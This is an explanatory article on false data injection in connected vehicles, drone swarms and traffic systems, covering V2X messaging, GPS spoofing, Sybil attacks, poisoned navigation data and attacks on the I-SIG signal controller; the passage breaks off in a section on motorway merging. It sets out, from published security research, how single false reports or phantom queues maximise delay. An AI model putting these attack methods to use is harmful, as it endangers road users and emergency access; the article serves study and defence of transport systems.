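# False data in cooperating autonomous vehicles and drones: consequences, evidence and assurance

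## How vehicles and drones share data, and how false data enters

A cooperative system is a set of vehicles, drones or roadside devices that act partly on data they receive from one another. A car on its own has only the data from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). In a cooperative system, it can also receive data about a car braking beyond a bend, a traffic light about to turn red or a queue several kilometres ahead. Volkswagen models with the necessary radio, such as the Golf 8 and the ID.3, have been on European roads since 2019. Groups of drones, known as swarms, share data in a similar way when they inspect infrastructure or support emergency services.

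All of this depends on the data being true. Sensing is compromised when an attacker or a fault has falsified or corrupted measurements, or reports of measurements, before a vehicle or drone uses them to make a decision. A vehicle can then brake for nothing or take the wrong road even though its brakes, radio and planning software all work as designed.

### Three channels

The first channel is V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), direct radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or other road users. The basic V2X message is a short status report in which each car broadcasts the time and its own position, speed, heading and dimensions. Europe uses the Cooperative Awareness Message and North America the Basic Safety Message, which does the same job. The current European specification, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness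 Service; Release 2* (2026), forbids receivers to forward Cooperative Awareness Messages, so they reach only receivers within radio range. A receiving car compares the sender's status with its own, estimates the risk of a collision and warns the driver if necessary. In a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another at short distances, the same kind of data feeds the controller that accelerates and brakes.

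The rate often given for V2X, ten messages a second, is the American requirement for safety messages. In Europe, ETSI requires at least one message a second and allows at most ten. Between those limits, a car sends a new message once its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, so if its software checks these conditions every tenth of a second, it sends a message every 0.3 seconds, or 3.3 a second. Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes*, recorded similar rates from three production Volkswagens driven around Ingolstadt. In town, roughly 70% of intervals corresponded to 2.5 or 3.3 messages a second. The usual rate was 5 on rural roads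 and 5 or 10 on the motorway. A receiver in town therefore has about three reports a second by which to judge a neighbouring vehicle.

Cars can also share data about their surroundings. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) analyses a message that lists the objects a car's sensors have detected, the areas the car classifies as empty and the range of its sensors. Such messages are the basis of collaborative perception, in which vehicles merge their sensor data to detect objects that one vehicle alone would miss. For example, a pedestrian has no V2X radio, but a car that detects the pedestrian can report this to a car that has not.

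Drones exchange positions, sensor readings and warnings about suspicious neighbours to navigate and coordinate a shared task. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, with links between the drones, a layer of ground stations and relay drones, and a cloud service above both. How often the drones send data depends on the swarm's design.

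The second channel carries data both ways through roadside units, which are radios at junctions and along roads. A unit broadcasts the state of each traffic signal and the best estimate of when it will change, most commonly ten times a second according to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a group of transport agencies. A second message describes the lanes so that a car can tell which signal applies to its lane. The car uses both messages to warn a driver who is about to run a red light.

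A roadside unit receives status messages from passing cars and can adjust the traffic signals to suit them. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG uses each car's reported position and speed to estimate when it will arrive at the stop line. An algorithm then searches for the order and length of green phases that give the least total delay. It repeats the calculation at each new stage of the signal cycle and must finish within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds. Tests at real junctions in Arizona and California showed a 26.6% reduction in delay. When fewer than about 95% of cars have the radio needed to send these messages, another algorithm infers the cars without it from the reports of those that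 do, so one car's report can affect what the system infers about several others.

The third channel is the cloud service of a company or a navigation app. Phones and vehicles upload their position and speed, and the service uses this data to calculate travel times and send back routes. Each company decides how often its devices report. Routing decisions are slower than braking decisions but affect far more people. Wang, Wang and Ban point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* that wrong travel times can send vehicles onto roads that are already congested.

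Fleets can use the same channel to train a shared model. In federated learning, each vehicle trains the model on its own data and uploads only the changes, which the service merges and sends back to all the vehicles. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) allows minutes to hours for each update, in a design presented without experiments. A false braking message matters for about a second, but a corrupted model stays in every car that installs it until someone replaces it.

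### Four entry points

False data injection is an attack that feeds invented or altered data into a system that otherwise works as designed. Many researchers use "data poisoning" only for attacks on a model's training data, while Wang, Wang and Ban also use it for attacks on live decisions. Where the false data enters matters more than the label, because it determines who ends up sending the data and which checks could catch it.

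False data can enter through the physical signal, before any computer processes it. GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and anyone can receive or imitate them. GPS jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that a receiver can't compute a position, which is disruptive but easy to notice. In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends counterfeit signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position that still looks normal. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that the attacker can shift this position gradually. The affected vehicle or drone then shares the wrong position as if it were correct. In a swarm, other drones adjust to the misplaced one, and the deviation can spread until the whole mission fails.

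Attackers can also blind a camera with strong light, or replay recorded reflections to a lidar so that it registers an earlier scene as the current one. Ansari and colleagues note that a car with a blinded sensor stops reporting objects that its neighbours can see, so a monitoring system may wrongly flag the car as hiding them.

False data can enter a third way, through a participant's own software. Chen and colleagues note that attackers can compromise the radio unit physically, wirelessly or through malware, and that the car may be their own. They can then control what the unit reports. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests detection on a public dataset with several types of false message: one fixed position repeated indefinitely, the true position plus a constant offset, random positions and random speeds. Another type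 contains no false value. The sender reports its true position but delays the message, so the report is out of date when it arrives.

Engineers call a member of a group a Byzantine agent if it may send arbitrary or misleading data, through malice or fault. The term deliberately covers both, because a hacked car, a dishonest owner and a broken speed sensor can all produce the same message, and the receiver has to cope with it before anyone knows the cause. Good behaviour so far doesn't prove that an agent is trustworthy. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe captured drones that behave correctly at first and turn against the swarm later.

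Finally, false data can enter through invented participants. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Medam describes an attacker who reports dozens or hundreds of nonexistent vehicles, enough to simulate a traffic jam, trigger widespread braking or outnumber the honest cars that can see a real hazard. Unlike a single car that reports an imaginary pedestrian, a Sybil attacker can back up a false report with others from invented vehicles, which defeats any check that counts votes.

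The usual defence is a central authority that issues identities, which *CATS* (2025) finds in several earlier designs. To prevent tracking, however, the authority gives each car a set of short-lived pseudonyms, so even an honest car has more than one identity. The defence therefore depends on preventing any car from using several at once.

An attacker can use more than one method at once. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) describes a possible attack that spoofs or blinds a car's sensors while also delaying its verification of incoming messages. The car then can't reliably use its sensors to check a doubtful message.

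### Authentication and truth

V2X messages carry digital signatures. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it against a public key in a certificate issued by a trusted authority. If the check succeeds, the message came from a holder of the secret key and nobody has altered it on the way. Receivers can therefore reject messages from anyone without a certified key and, with the help of time stamps, detect most attempts to replay old messages.

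A receiver can accept a correctly signed message whose content is false. Under ETSI's specification, it accepts a signed message if the certificate is valid and permits that kind of message. An ordinary car therefore cannot pass itself off as an ambulance, but it can send a validly signed message that puts it 50 metres from where it really is. The specification lists checking the content of received messages as an optional function.

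Ansari and colleagues call the result "authenticated-but-wrong" data. The sender may be an insider (an attacker with valid credentials) or an honest car whose GPS receiver or camera has been spoofed. The signature is valid in both cases. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the cryptography has not failed. The study by Chen and colleagues illustrates this by assuming that the certificate system works perfectly and letting the attacker falsify only position and speed.

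Roadside equipment has the same gap. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) reports that carmakers had held back V2X safety functions partly because they had no way to trust that junctions broadcast accurate data. The project's solution was to test a junction and then record the result in its security certificate. The certificate then provides some assurance of accuracy, but only for the junction as tested, not for each later message.

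A receiver can try to judge the content itself, by checking whether the reported movement is physically possible or matches its own sensor data. Both checks have limits. Cars share data to learn about places their own sensors cannot reach, where they have nothing to compare a report with. Overly strict checks are also dangerous. Medam argues that discarding a genuine emergency message to keep out a false one only replaces one safety failure with another.

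### One false report, step by step

*Misbehavior Detection and Prevention in Connected, Automated Driving* (Kargl, 2021) gives the example of a platoon in which car A drives steadily ahead of car B, and car C follows B. Car A, which has a valid certificate, broadcasts a message falsely claiming to be braking sharply. The message also gives a false position consistent with braking, closer to B than A really is.

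Car B verifies the signature and updates its internal map of the surroundings. Its belief is now that the car ahead is close and slowing down. Based on this belief, B's controller calculates that the gap is closing and applies the brakes. This decision is correct for the situation on the map.

From this point the disruption spreads without any further false data. B really is slowing down, so its status messages are true and C's radar confirms them. C and every car behind it have good reason to brake. An investigator who examined only C's data would find no false entry. The platoon loses some time if the gaps are wide enough, but if they are short and one car reacts late, it may hit the car in front.

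B also has a radar, which shows A's actual position. B's response depends on how much weight its software gives to each source. A false report can affect a car even if the car's software does not accept it as true. Ansari and colleagues consider a car that gives equal weight to its sensors and its radio and enters a fail-safe mode whenever the two conflict. An attacker can trigger that mode by reporting a phantom vehicle, because the report contradicts the sensors.

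### The outcomes

*Application level attacks on Connected Vehicle Protocols* groups the consequences of such attacks under safety, performance and fairness, where unfairness means that one vehicle cheats to get through a junction at the expense of others. Studies of false data mostly measure narrower outcomes, six of which recur.

Delay is the time a vehicle takes to make a trip or cross a junction, minus the time it would take at the speed limit with no stops and no other traffic. A road or junction is congested when more vehicles arrive than it can let through, and queues grow. A false report can delay a single car without causing congestion. Slower learning means that agents which learn from one another's experience need more trials to reach a given standard, or never reach it.

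Unnecessary braking is braking for a hazard that does not exist. It counts as an outcome even when nobody is hurt, because it puts the vehicles behind at risk. A collision is physical contact with another vehicle, a person or an object. An incomplete mission is one in which a drone or swarm fails to reach its destination, cover its area or finish its task, whether or not any drone is lost.

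## Mathematical models of route choice under false traffic data

Of the six outcomes, delay and congestion are the easiest to study with equations. Drivers choose roads partly by their reported travel times, and the real travel time on each road depends on how many drivers choose it. A false report therefore diverts drivers and causes real congestion. Demonstrations on Google Maps and Waze have shown that outsiders can make a navigation service display traffic jams that don't exist. Modellers assume such attacks are possible and calculate how much damage well-planned false reports could do across a city.

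### From a false delay to a real one

The usual starting point is a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in a 1964 manual:

W(n) = f(1 + b(n/c)^p)

W(n) is the time it takes to drive along a road when n vehicles use it. The free-flow time f is the time on an empty road, and the capacity c is the number of vehicles the road can carry in the period. The parameter b is the fraction by which travel time has risen when the road is at capacity, and p controls how sharply it rises around that point. With the common values b = 0.15 and p = 4, the drive takes less than 1% longer than on an empty road when the road is at half its capacity, 15% longer at capacity, and 76% longer at one and a half times capacity.

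Suppose 4,000 vehicles can choose between two roads. Road 1 has a free-flow time of 10 minutes and a capacity of 3,000 vehicles. Road 2 has a free-flow time of 12 minutes and a capacity of 2,000. With accurate data, drivers switch to the quicker road until both take 12.04 minutes, with 3,239 vehicles on road 1 and 761 on road 2. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, which *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) defines as a flow in which no driver would gain by changing route alone.

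Now suppose an attacker makes the app add a false 5-minute delay to road 1. Drivers move to road 2 until the displayed times match again, at 15.15 minutes. By then 2,301 vehicles are on road 2, where the trip actually takes 15.15 minutes. The 1,699 drivers left on road 1 arrive in 10.15 minutes. Total travel time rises by 8%, or about a minute per driver.

| False delay on road 1 | Vehicles on road 1 | Vehicles on road 2 | Real time, road 1 | Real time, road 2 | Total travel time |
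|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,239 | 761 | 12.04 min | 12.04 min | 803 vehicle-hours |
| 1.6 min | 2,594 | 1,406 | 10.84 min | 12.44 min | 760 vehicle-hours |
| 5 min | 1,699 | 2,301 | 10.15 min | 15.15 min | 869 vehicle-hours |

The drivers who lose time have no reason to suspect a problem, because the app's forecast for road 2 was correct. Only drivers on road 1 find that the forecast was wrong, and they are unlikely to complain because they arrive earlier than predicted.

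In the middle row of the table, a false delay of 1.6 minutes reduces total travel time by 5%, and in this example any false delay shorter than about 3.5 minutes saves time overall. This can happen because a Wardrop equilibrium is usually not the best outcome for drivers as a group. Each driver takes the road that is quickest for them and ignores the delay they cause to everyone behind. Navigation companies can use this deliberately. According to an SFGate report relayed in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), Google researchers rerouted a small portion of Google Maps drivers in ten US cities to try to spread traffic evenly.

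An attacker who wants to cause harm therefore has to choose the size and place of the false delay with some care. In the more general model in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2022), however, the damage changes smoothly as the attacker adjusts the false data, so an attacker can find the most harmful setting by gradual trial and error.

The formula also assumes that traffic has settled, and it leaves out queues and jams that spill back through a junction. In the example, road 2 carries 15% more traffic than its capacity, but the traffic only slows down. On a real road, a queue would grow for as long as the overload lasted, so the formula may understate the harm from a long attack.

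### Searching for the worst attack

A city network, unlike a two-road model, is too complex to solve by hand. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for the most damaging attack on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Travel times follow the Bureau of Public Roads formula. At each junction, a vehicle takes the route to its destination with the shortest displayed time. The attacker can add false delays to any roads, but the delays in each time step must add up to a fixed total.

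The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, here the number of vehicles still on the road at each step. Choosing delays for thousands of roads at once would be hard for a single program, so they divided the network into four districts. One program split the budget among the districts, and four others each split one district's share among its roads. In the simulation, the attack raised total travel time by 50%.

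A cruder attack, which spread the budget in proportion to traffic, sometimes left drivers better off than no attack. As with the 1.6-minute delay, this happened because the false data moved some vehicles off roads that were normally overcrowded.

### A game between attacker and detector

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) removed the attacker's budget from the 2024 model and added a detector. An attacker who exaggerates now risks discovery, and this risk limits the attack in place of the budget.

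The model also makes route choice probabilistic. At each junction, a vehicle calculates a time C for each road it could take next, which is the displayed time on that road plus the shortest displayed time from the end of it to the destination. It chooses each road with a probability proportional to e^(−θC). With θ = 0, every road is equally likely, and the larger θ is, the more likely vehicles are to take the route with the shortest displayed time. The experiments used θ = 1, so if two routes differ by one time step, 73% of vehicles take the quicker one, and if they differ by five, 99% do.

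The attacker observes every vehicle's location and destination and tries to maximise total travel time. The detector observes only the displayed travel times over the last few steps, and at each step it decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm removes all false delays for the rest of the simulation, while a false alarm incurs a fixed penalty. The detector aims to minimise total travel time plus these penalties.

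Its task is difficult because an attack produces two kinds of unusual data: false delays and accurate data about congestion on the roads to which drivers have moved. The congestion data can look like those from an ordinary busy day.

A detector trained on one known attack would fail once the attacker changed tactics. The researchers therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing its own. They computed it in rounds:

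1. Start with an attacker who never attacks and a detector that never raises an alarm.
2. Simulate each attack strategy found so far against each detection strategy. Use the results to calculate how often each side should play each of its strategies.
3. Train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against the detector's current mix of strategies, and then a new detector against the attacker's mix.
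4. Add the new strategies to the collection and return to the second step, for ten rounds in all.

This procedure is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium if each newly trained strategy is the best possible reply. Strategies found by trial and error may not be, so the guarantee does not apply, though the researchers report that the process settled after a few rounds. The "worst-case" attacker is therefore the worst one found in training, and a better search might find a more harmful one.

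### What the detector achieved

The researchers tested the method on the Sioux Falls network and two smaller networks, generated at random to resemble real road systems. They compared it with two simpler attacks and an existing statistical detector, which raises an alarm when travel times become too improbable.

| Network | Junctions / road segments | Extra travel time at equilibrium | Attack's advantage over best alternative | Detector's advantage over best alternative |
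|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generated | 6 / 16 | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| Larger generated | 20 / 55 | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 / 76 | 38% | 22% | 14% |

The percentages in the "extra travel time" column most plausibly measure the harm that remains with the detector in place. The paper's wording, that the detector "limits total travel time deviations by" these percentages, could also describe a reduction. But the comparison is with traffic under no attack, and in the conclusion the deviations are limited "to 34%". If so, a skilled attacker in Sioux Falls still adds 38% to total travel time against the best detector the researchers could train.

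The detector's advantage also varies by network. On the smallest network, the detector is only 4% better than the best alternative, although the difference is statistically significant over 64 simulation runs. Each run lasts 50 time steps, which limits the damage any attack can do. The attacker can only add delays, so the results do not cover an attack that hides a real traffic jam.

### An attacker with only a road map

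Eghtesad and colleagues assume an attacker who knows where every driver in a city is going. No real attacker knows this, but the assumption is useful because a detector that can withstand such an attacker should also withstand a weaker one. But the assumption can direct money to the wrong places. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (2024) argues that planning for the worst case often leads to overly conservative defences. It instead proposes grouping the likely attacks and using a limited resource, such as the flight time of surveillance drones, to check the real traffic on selected roads.

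Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, modelled an attacker who has far less information and sends false traffic alerts directly to drivers in Chicago. They first showed 3,301 survey participants a text message about an accident and asked how likely they were to follow its advice to take another route, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 89% answered 6 or more. Among 1,000 participants asked about a sign saying that the road ahead was closed, 97% did.

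The researchers then proved that choosing the most disruptive set of streets is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every case in a practical amount of time. They conclude that an attacker has to settle for an imperfect choice. This offers only limited protection, because an attacker does not need the best possible plan.

Their own imperfect method needs only a road map. It repeatedly picks the street that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between junctions. They tested it on ten targets in a simulation of one day's traffic, with more than five million trips. Drivers who believed the alert avoided the targeted streets, and the others kept to their usual routes. When half of the drivers believed it, 9.3% of drivers had a longer trip and 7.3% had a shorter one. With targets chosen at random, 5.5% had a longer trip and 5.6% had a shorter one, so a road map alone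 gives an attacker an advantage over guessing.

The number of trips delayed by an hour or more rose from about 1,100 when 25% of drivers followed the alert to about 29,300 when 75% did, which is still less than 1% of the day's trips. Concentrating all ten targets in the central business district spread the disruption further, up to 2 km from the nearest target.

Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drivers choose the shortest route by distance and do not change it when a jam builds up. Real navigation apps would direct later drivers around the new congestion, so the simulation may exaggerate how long the jams last. Its average trip time was realistic, at 22.6 minutes compared with 23.2 in a national driving survey.

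### How many drivers obey the app

The two-road example assumed that every driver believed the app. Suppose instead that only some do, and the rest stay on their usual roads. If 25% of drivers follow the app, the false 5-minute delay moves only about 800 vehicles to road 2, and total travel time falls by 5%. If 40% follow it, total travel time rises by 1%. At about 48%, the increase reaches its maximum of 8%, and higher compliance has no further effect. The same false delay can therefore reduce or increase total travel time, depending on whether compliance is below or above a threshold between 25% and 40%.

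Route recommendations can also make traffic less efficient when the data are not falsified. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) found that this is likely when a large share of drivers use an app and follow its recommendations closely.

Evidence on how closely drivers follow route recommendations is mixed. Guin, Hunter and Watkins interviewed 237 people for *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021). Of the app users, 71% followed the suggested route on at least 80% of their trips, but they wanted to save 3 to 5 minutes before they would change route. Observed trips suggest lower compliance. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019), drivers kept to the recommended route throughout on only 12 of 65 recorded trips. In a survey of 1,601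 UK drivers by the motoring organisation RAC, reported in TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, 89% of sat-nav users said they sometimes ignored the directions.

Even the high figures may overstate how many drivers an attack could divert, because apps often recommend the road a driver would have taken anyway, and those trips count as compliance. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) formalises this point in a model where a traffic planner learns about compliance only by asking some travellers to leave their default route. An attacker depends on travellers following that kind of recommendation. Compliance in the model also depends on how well earlier recommendations turned out, so drivers could gradually stop following false ones during a long attack.

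Even when nobody is attacking, drivers do not behave like the ideal drivers of a Wardrop equilibrium. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) found from GPS records in Minneapolis–St. Paul that most people did not take the shortest path. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* compared recorded routes with the fastest routes at equilibrium, and only about 28% matched completely.

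The random element in the model of Eghtesad and colleagues captures part of this. But every vehicle in that model receives the false times, and almost all of them respond when the difference is large. A commuter who never opens the app behaves quite differently, so the model better describes a fleet of automated cars that take their routes directly from a navigation service.

Designers should measure how even automated cars respond to traffic reports, rather than assume the response. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) placed AI agents in a commuting game with two roads. Some received a report naming the road that had been less crowded, with a warning that many other drivers would see the report and switch. The agents tended to avoid that road, while people given the same warning tended to take it. The same false report could therefore push automated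 and human drivers in opposite directions.

### Steady traffic and perfect alarms

Eghtesad and colleagues also trained their detector on unusually predictable traffic. The number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05%, or one car in 2,000. The 2024 experiments allowed 5%, and the 0.05% may be an error for the same setting. Either variation is small compared with the effect of a snowstorm, a football match or a closed bridge. The researchers argue that the penalty for false alarms can train a detector to ignore congestion from accidents and public events, but their experiments included no such events, so this is untested.

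The penalty for a false alarm was small. The published settings give it a value of 1, while the detector's other penalty counts every vehicle still on the road at each step. Unless the software rescales these numbers, a false alarm is penalized no more than delaying one vehicle by one step. The operator of a real navigation service would penalize false alarms far more heavily, since each one would discard good traffic data for a whole city. The reported results give total travel times but no false positive rate, the share of honest cases that a detector wrongly flags as attacks.

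The model's most optimistic assumption is that after a correct alarm, all the false data vanishes immediately and never returns. In practice, the researchers note, an operator would block untrusted sources or fall back on historical averages and trusted road sensors. Blocking requires knowing which sources are false, and a Sybil attacker can return under new identities. Historical averages do not include today's accidents. Vehicles already stuck on the wrong road remain there after the data is corrected. The equilibrium results therefore assume a nearly ideal response to an alarm, and a slower or less accurate response would undo less of the damage.

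### When the cars themselves stop

All of these models let traffic keep moving. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) considered what would happen if many connected cars stopped at once and became obstacles. They did not model how the cars came to stop, but they mention direct hacks, false reports of objects on the road, and security software that halts a car when it detects a problem. The last case resembles a minimal risk condition, the safe stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Stopping may be the safest choice for each car but still be dangerous for a city if thousands stop together.

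Their model rests on percolation, the sudden point at which scattered obstacles join up into a barrier. Disabled cars block a road completely if they stand so close together across all its lanes that no other car can weave between them. The probability of this is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(k−1) × (2 − s/L)^(k−1)]^((Lρ)^k)

where L is the length of the road, k the number of lanes and ρ the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, twice the space that a car occupies in dense traffic. If two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are closer together than s, nothing can pass between them.

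On a two-lane road 1 km long with six disabled cars in each lane, a given pair of disabled cars, one from each lane, has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. With 36 such pairs, the chance that at least one blocks it is 64%. On a three-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane, the chance falls to 15%, because three cars have to line up. The formula closely matched both the researchers' traffic simulations and tests in which they "disabled" randomly chosen cars in recordings of real traffic.

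They then applied it to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the street network broke into disconnected pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. That density is about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30% of the cars present in moderate traffic. Fewer disabled cars could still cause serious local disruption. In one simulation, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park, while over 95% of streets across Manhattan stayed open.

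Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for about 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculate that if all of one company's cars stopped at rush hour, the chance of the city's road network breaking up would exceed 40%. With two companies, it would exceed 95%. They assume that every car of a brand, including old ones, is connected and vulnerable. Their calculation covers only the first moments, before anyone has towed or pushed a car aside. There was no comparable event to check it against when the paper appeared, but many vehicles have since halted at once in a fleet stoppage in Wuhan.

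The researchers propose dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the cars, a successful attack on one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city. This protection depends on the networks being truly independent. If all 20 ran the same software, an attacker could use a single flaw against all of them.

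## Traffic simulations: signals, merging lanes and platoons

City-wide models of route choice calculate how many vehicles use each road. Traffic simulators move each vehicle separately, in steps of a fraction of a second, according to rules for following, braking and changing lanes. Researchers can therefore feed a false message to one signal controller or one car and measure the effect on every vehicle nearby.

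### Why one late car can hold a green light

The US-sponsored signal controller I-SIG estimates when a connected car will reach the stop line by dividing the car's reported distance by its reported speed. A car 150 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second is due in 15 seconds. I-SIG enters the car in a table with a row for each second and a column for each of the junction's eight signal phases. A phase is the green light for one movement, such as a left turn from the north. A queuing model then estimates how long each car would be delayed under any possible signal plan.

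The algorithm plans in stages, which alternate between the two crossing roads. In theory it can plan as many stages as it needs to serve every car, but the computer in the roadside unit has only a few seconds, so by default I-SIG plans two stages and each phase gets one green light in the plan. Among the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, I-SIG picks the one with the least delay, so it will serve one extra car no matter how much longer the others have to wait.

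Chen and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit this rule with a single false report. Suppose the real cars on the main road will all clear the junction within 12 seconds, and a false message reports another car due in 30. The plan has no later green light for that car, so I-SIG extends the existing one, up to the permitted maximum, while real cars wait on the side road. The attacker's car can be parked at a nearby petrol station, because I-SIG checks only that the reported position lies within the boundaries of the junction.

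The researchers tried every possible false arrival time and phase on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic in which all cars were connected. The most harmful report in each snapshot raised total delay by 68.1% on average. I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6% in its road tests, so an attacked junction would have about 23% more delay than one without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). This comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different junctions.

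One defence is to plan further ahead. With four or more stages, each phase gets a second green light, so I-SIG can leave the late car until then. When Chen and colleagues switched to five stages, the added delay fell from 68.1% to 11.5%. Much of the remaining added delay came from false cars in empty lanes, which forced I-SIG to give those lanes a green light for at least seven seconds.

I-SIG's developers told the researchers that they chose two-stage planning because their roadside computers were too slow for more stages. Planning two stages took up to about 1.2 seconds, while planning three took more than 3 seconds, which was too close to the deadline. The choice had seemed harmless because two-stage planning causes only 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning when vehicles report true data. Faster computers may have removed this limit since 2018.

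### Phantom queues when few cars are connected

When fewer than 95% of cars have a radio, I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. In each lane it finds the connected car that has stopped farthest from the stop line and treats the queue as reaching back to that car. It then divides the queue's length by 6.56 metres, the space it allows for each car. If an attacker reports a stopped car 200 metres back in an empty lane, I-SIG adds about 30 cars that do not exist and gives them green time.

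To measure the effect over a longer period, Chen and colleagues filmed a real junction for an hour and reproduced its layout and traffic in a simulator. This time the attacker sent a false report every time I-SIG made a new plan, and had only a few seconds to choose each report.

| Share of cars with a radio | Added delay, two-stage planning | Added delay, five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
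| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

With the default two-stage planning, the attack is no worse when few cars are connected. The late-arrival attack works at any share of connected cars and does more harm than a phantom queue. Five-stage planning largely prevents the late-arrival attack but makes phantom queues far more damaging.

This is because a longer plan lets I-SIG postpone some real cars to a later green light. When I-SIG next plans, the attacker adds another phantom queue, and I-SIG postpones the same cars again. In the simulation, the queue of cars waiting to turn left outgrew its short lane and blocked the lanes beside it. I-SIG then counted more than 80 cars in those lanes, many of them phantoms, and gave the left turn only the minimum green time. Whenever some of the waiting cars got into the left-turn lane, the cars behind them soon blocked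 the other lanes again.

In one run, this jam began after about 19 minutes. It cleared ten minutes later but returned within about a minute and kept recurring until the end of the hour. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived on the worst-affected approach during the rest of the hour. About half took nearly three minutes to make a trip that normally takes 28 seconds, and 22% took more than seven minutes. These times are for one approach in one run, while the table gives averages for the whole junction.

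The build-up also shows why testers should simulate attacks over time. When the researchers applied phantom queues to isolated snapshots, five-stage planning appeared to limit the added delay to about 34%, but the hour-long simulations produced four to five times as much.

A city that gave its roadside units faster computers and changed nothing else would therefore make its junctions more vulnerable until almost all cars were connected. The US Department of Transportation estimated that this would take 25 to 30 years from the date of a legal requirement. Chen and colleagues recommend a new method of estimating queues during this period. They also suggest checking reports against equipment that an attacker cannot easily control, such as cameras or the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. They tested neither idea. According to their conference slides, they reported the problems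 to the department and to its pilot sites in New York and Tampa.

### An attacker who has to guess the rules

The attacker in these simulations can run a copy of I-SIG. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) asked whether keeping the control logic secret would protect a junction. Their attacker only listens to the messages that cars and the roadside unit broadcast, and uses them to train decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to predict how long each green light will last.

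After 30 simulated hours, covering 2,206 signal plans, the decision trees could predict I-SIG's plans well from only the number of cars approaching and the expected arrival time of the last one. The trees also matched I-SIG's performance closely. When the researchers let them control the signals in its place, total delay was only 1.5% higher.

Using this imitation, an attacker raised total delay by 19% with one false car per signal plan and by 23% with up to ten. Secrecy therefore does not prevent the attack. It may not explain why the added delay is so much smaller than the 66.7% that Chen and colleagues measured, either. Huang and colleagues' attacker tries to change the green times as much as possible, which does not necessarily cause the longest delay, and the two studies simulated different junctions.

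Huang and colleagues discuss two defences but do not test them. A city could vary its signal times slightly at random to make them harder to learn, but this would waste some green time even when there is no attack. It could also look for cars that approach unusually slowly, since a faked late arrival has to look like a slow approach.

False data can also improve traffic at a signal, as it sometimes does for route choice. Many existing signals extend a green light while detectors in the road register cars. At one simulated junction of this kind, the worst false detector data raised total delay about sixfold, but hiding cars in the left-turn lanes reduced it by 5%. Few cars were turning left, and shortening their green lights gave everyone else more time.

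### False cars at a motorway merge

False data can make a signal controller delay traffic, but separate hardware prevents it from showing green to conflicting movements. Systems that coordinate automated cars without traffic lights have no such safeguard, and they control the cars' speed directly.

Zhao, Abdo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments*, simulated a slip road joining a motorway. A roadside unit puts the connected automated cars in order of their distance from the merging point. It then calculates an acceleration a for each car that follows another:

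a = k_d(g − g_safe) + k_v(v_front − v)

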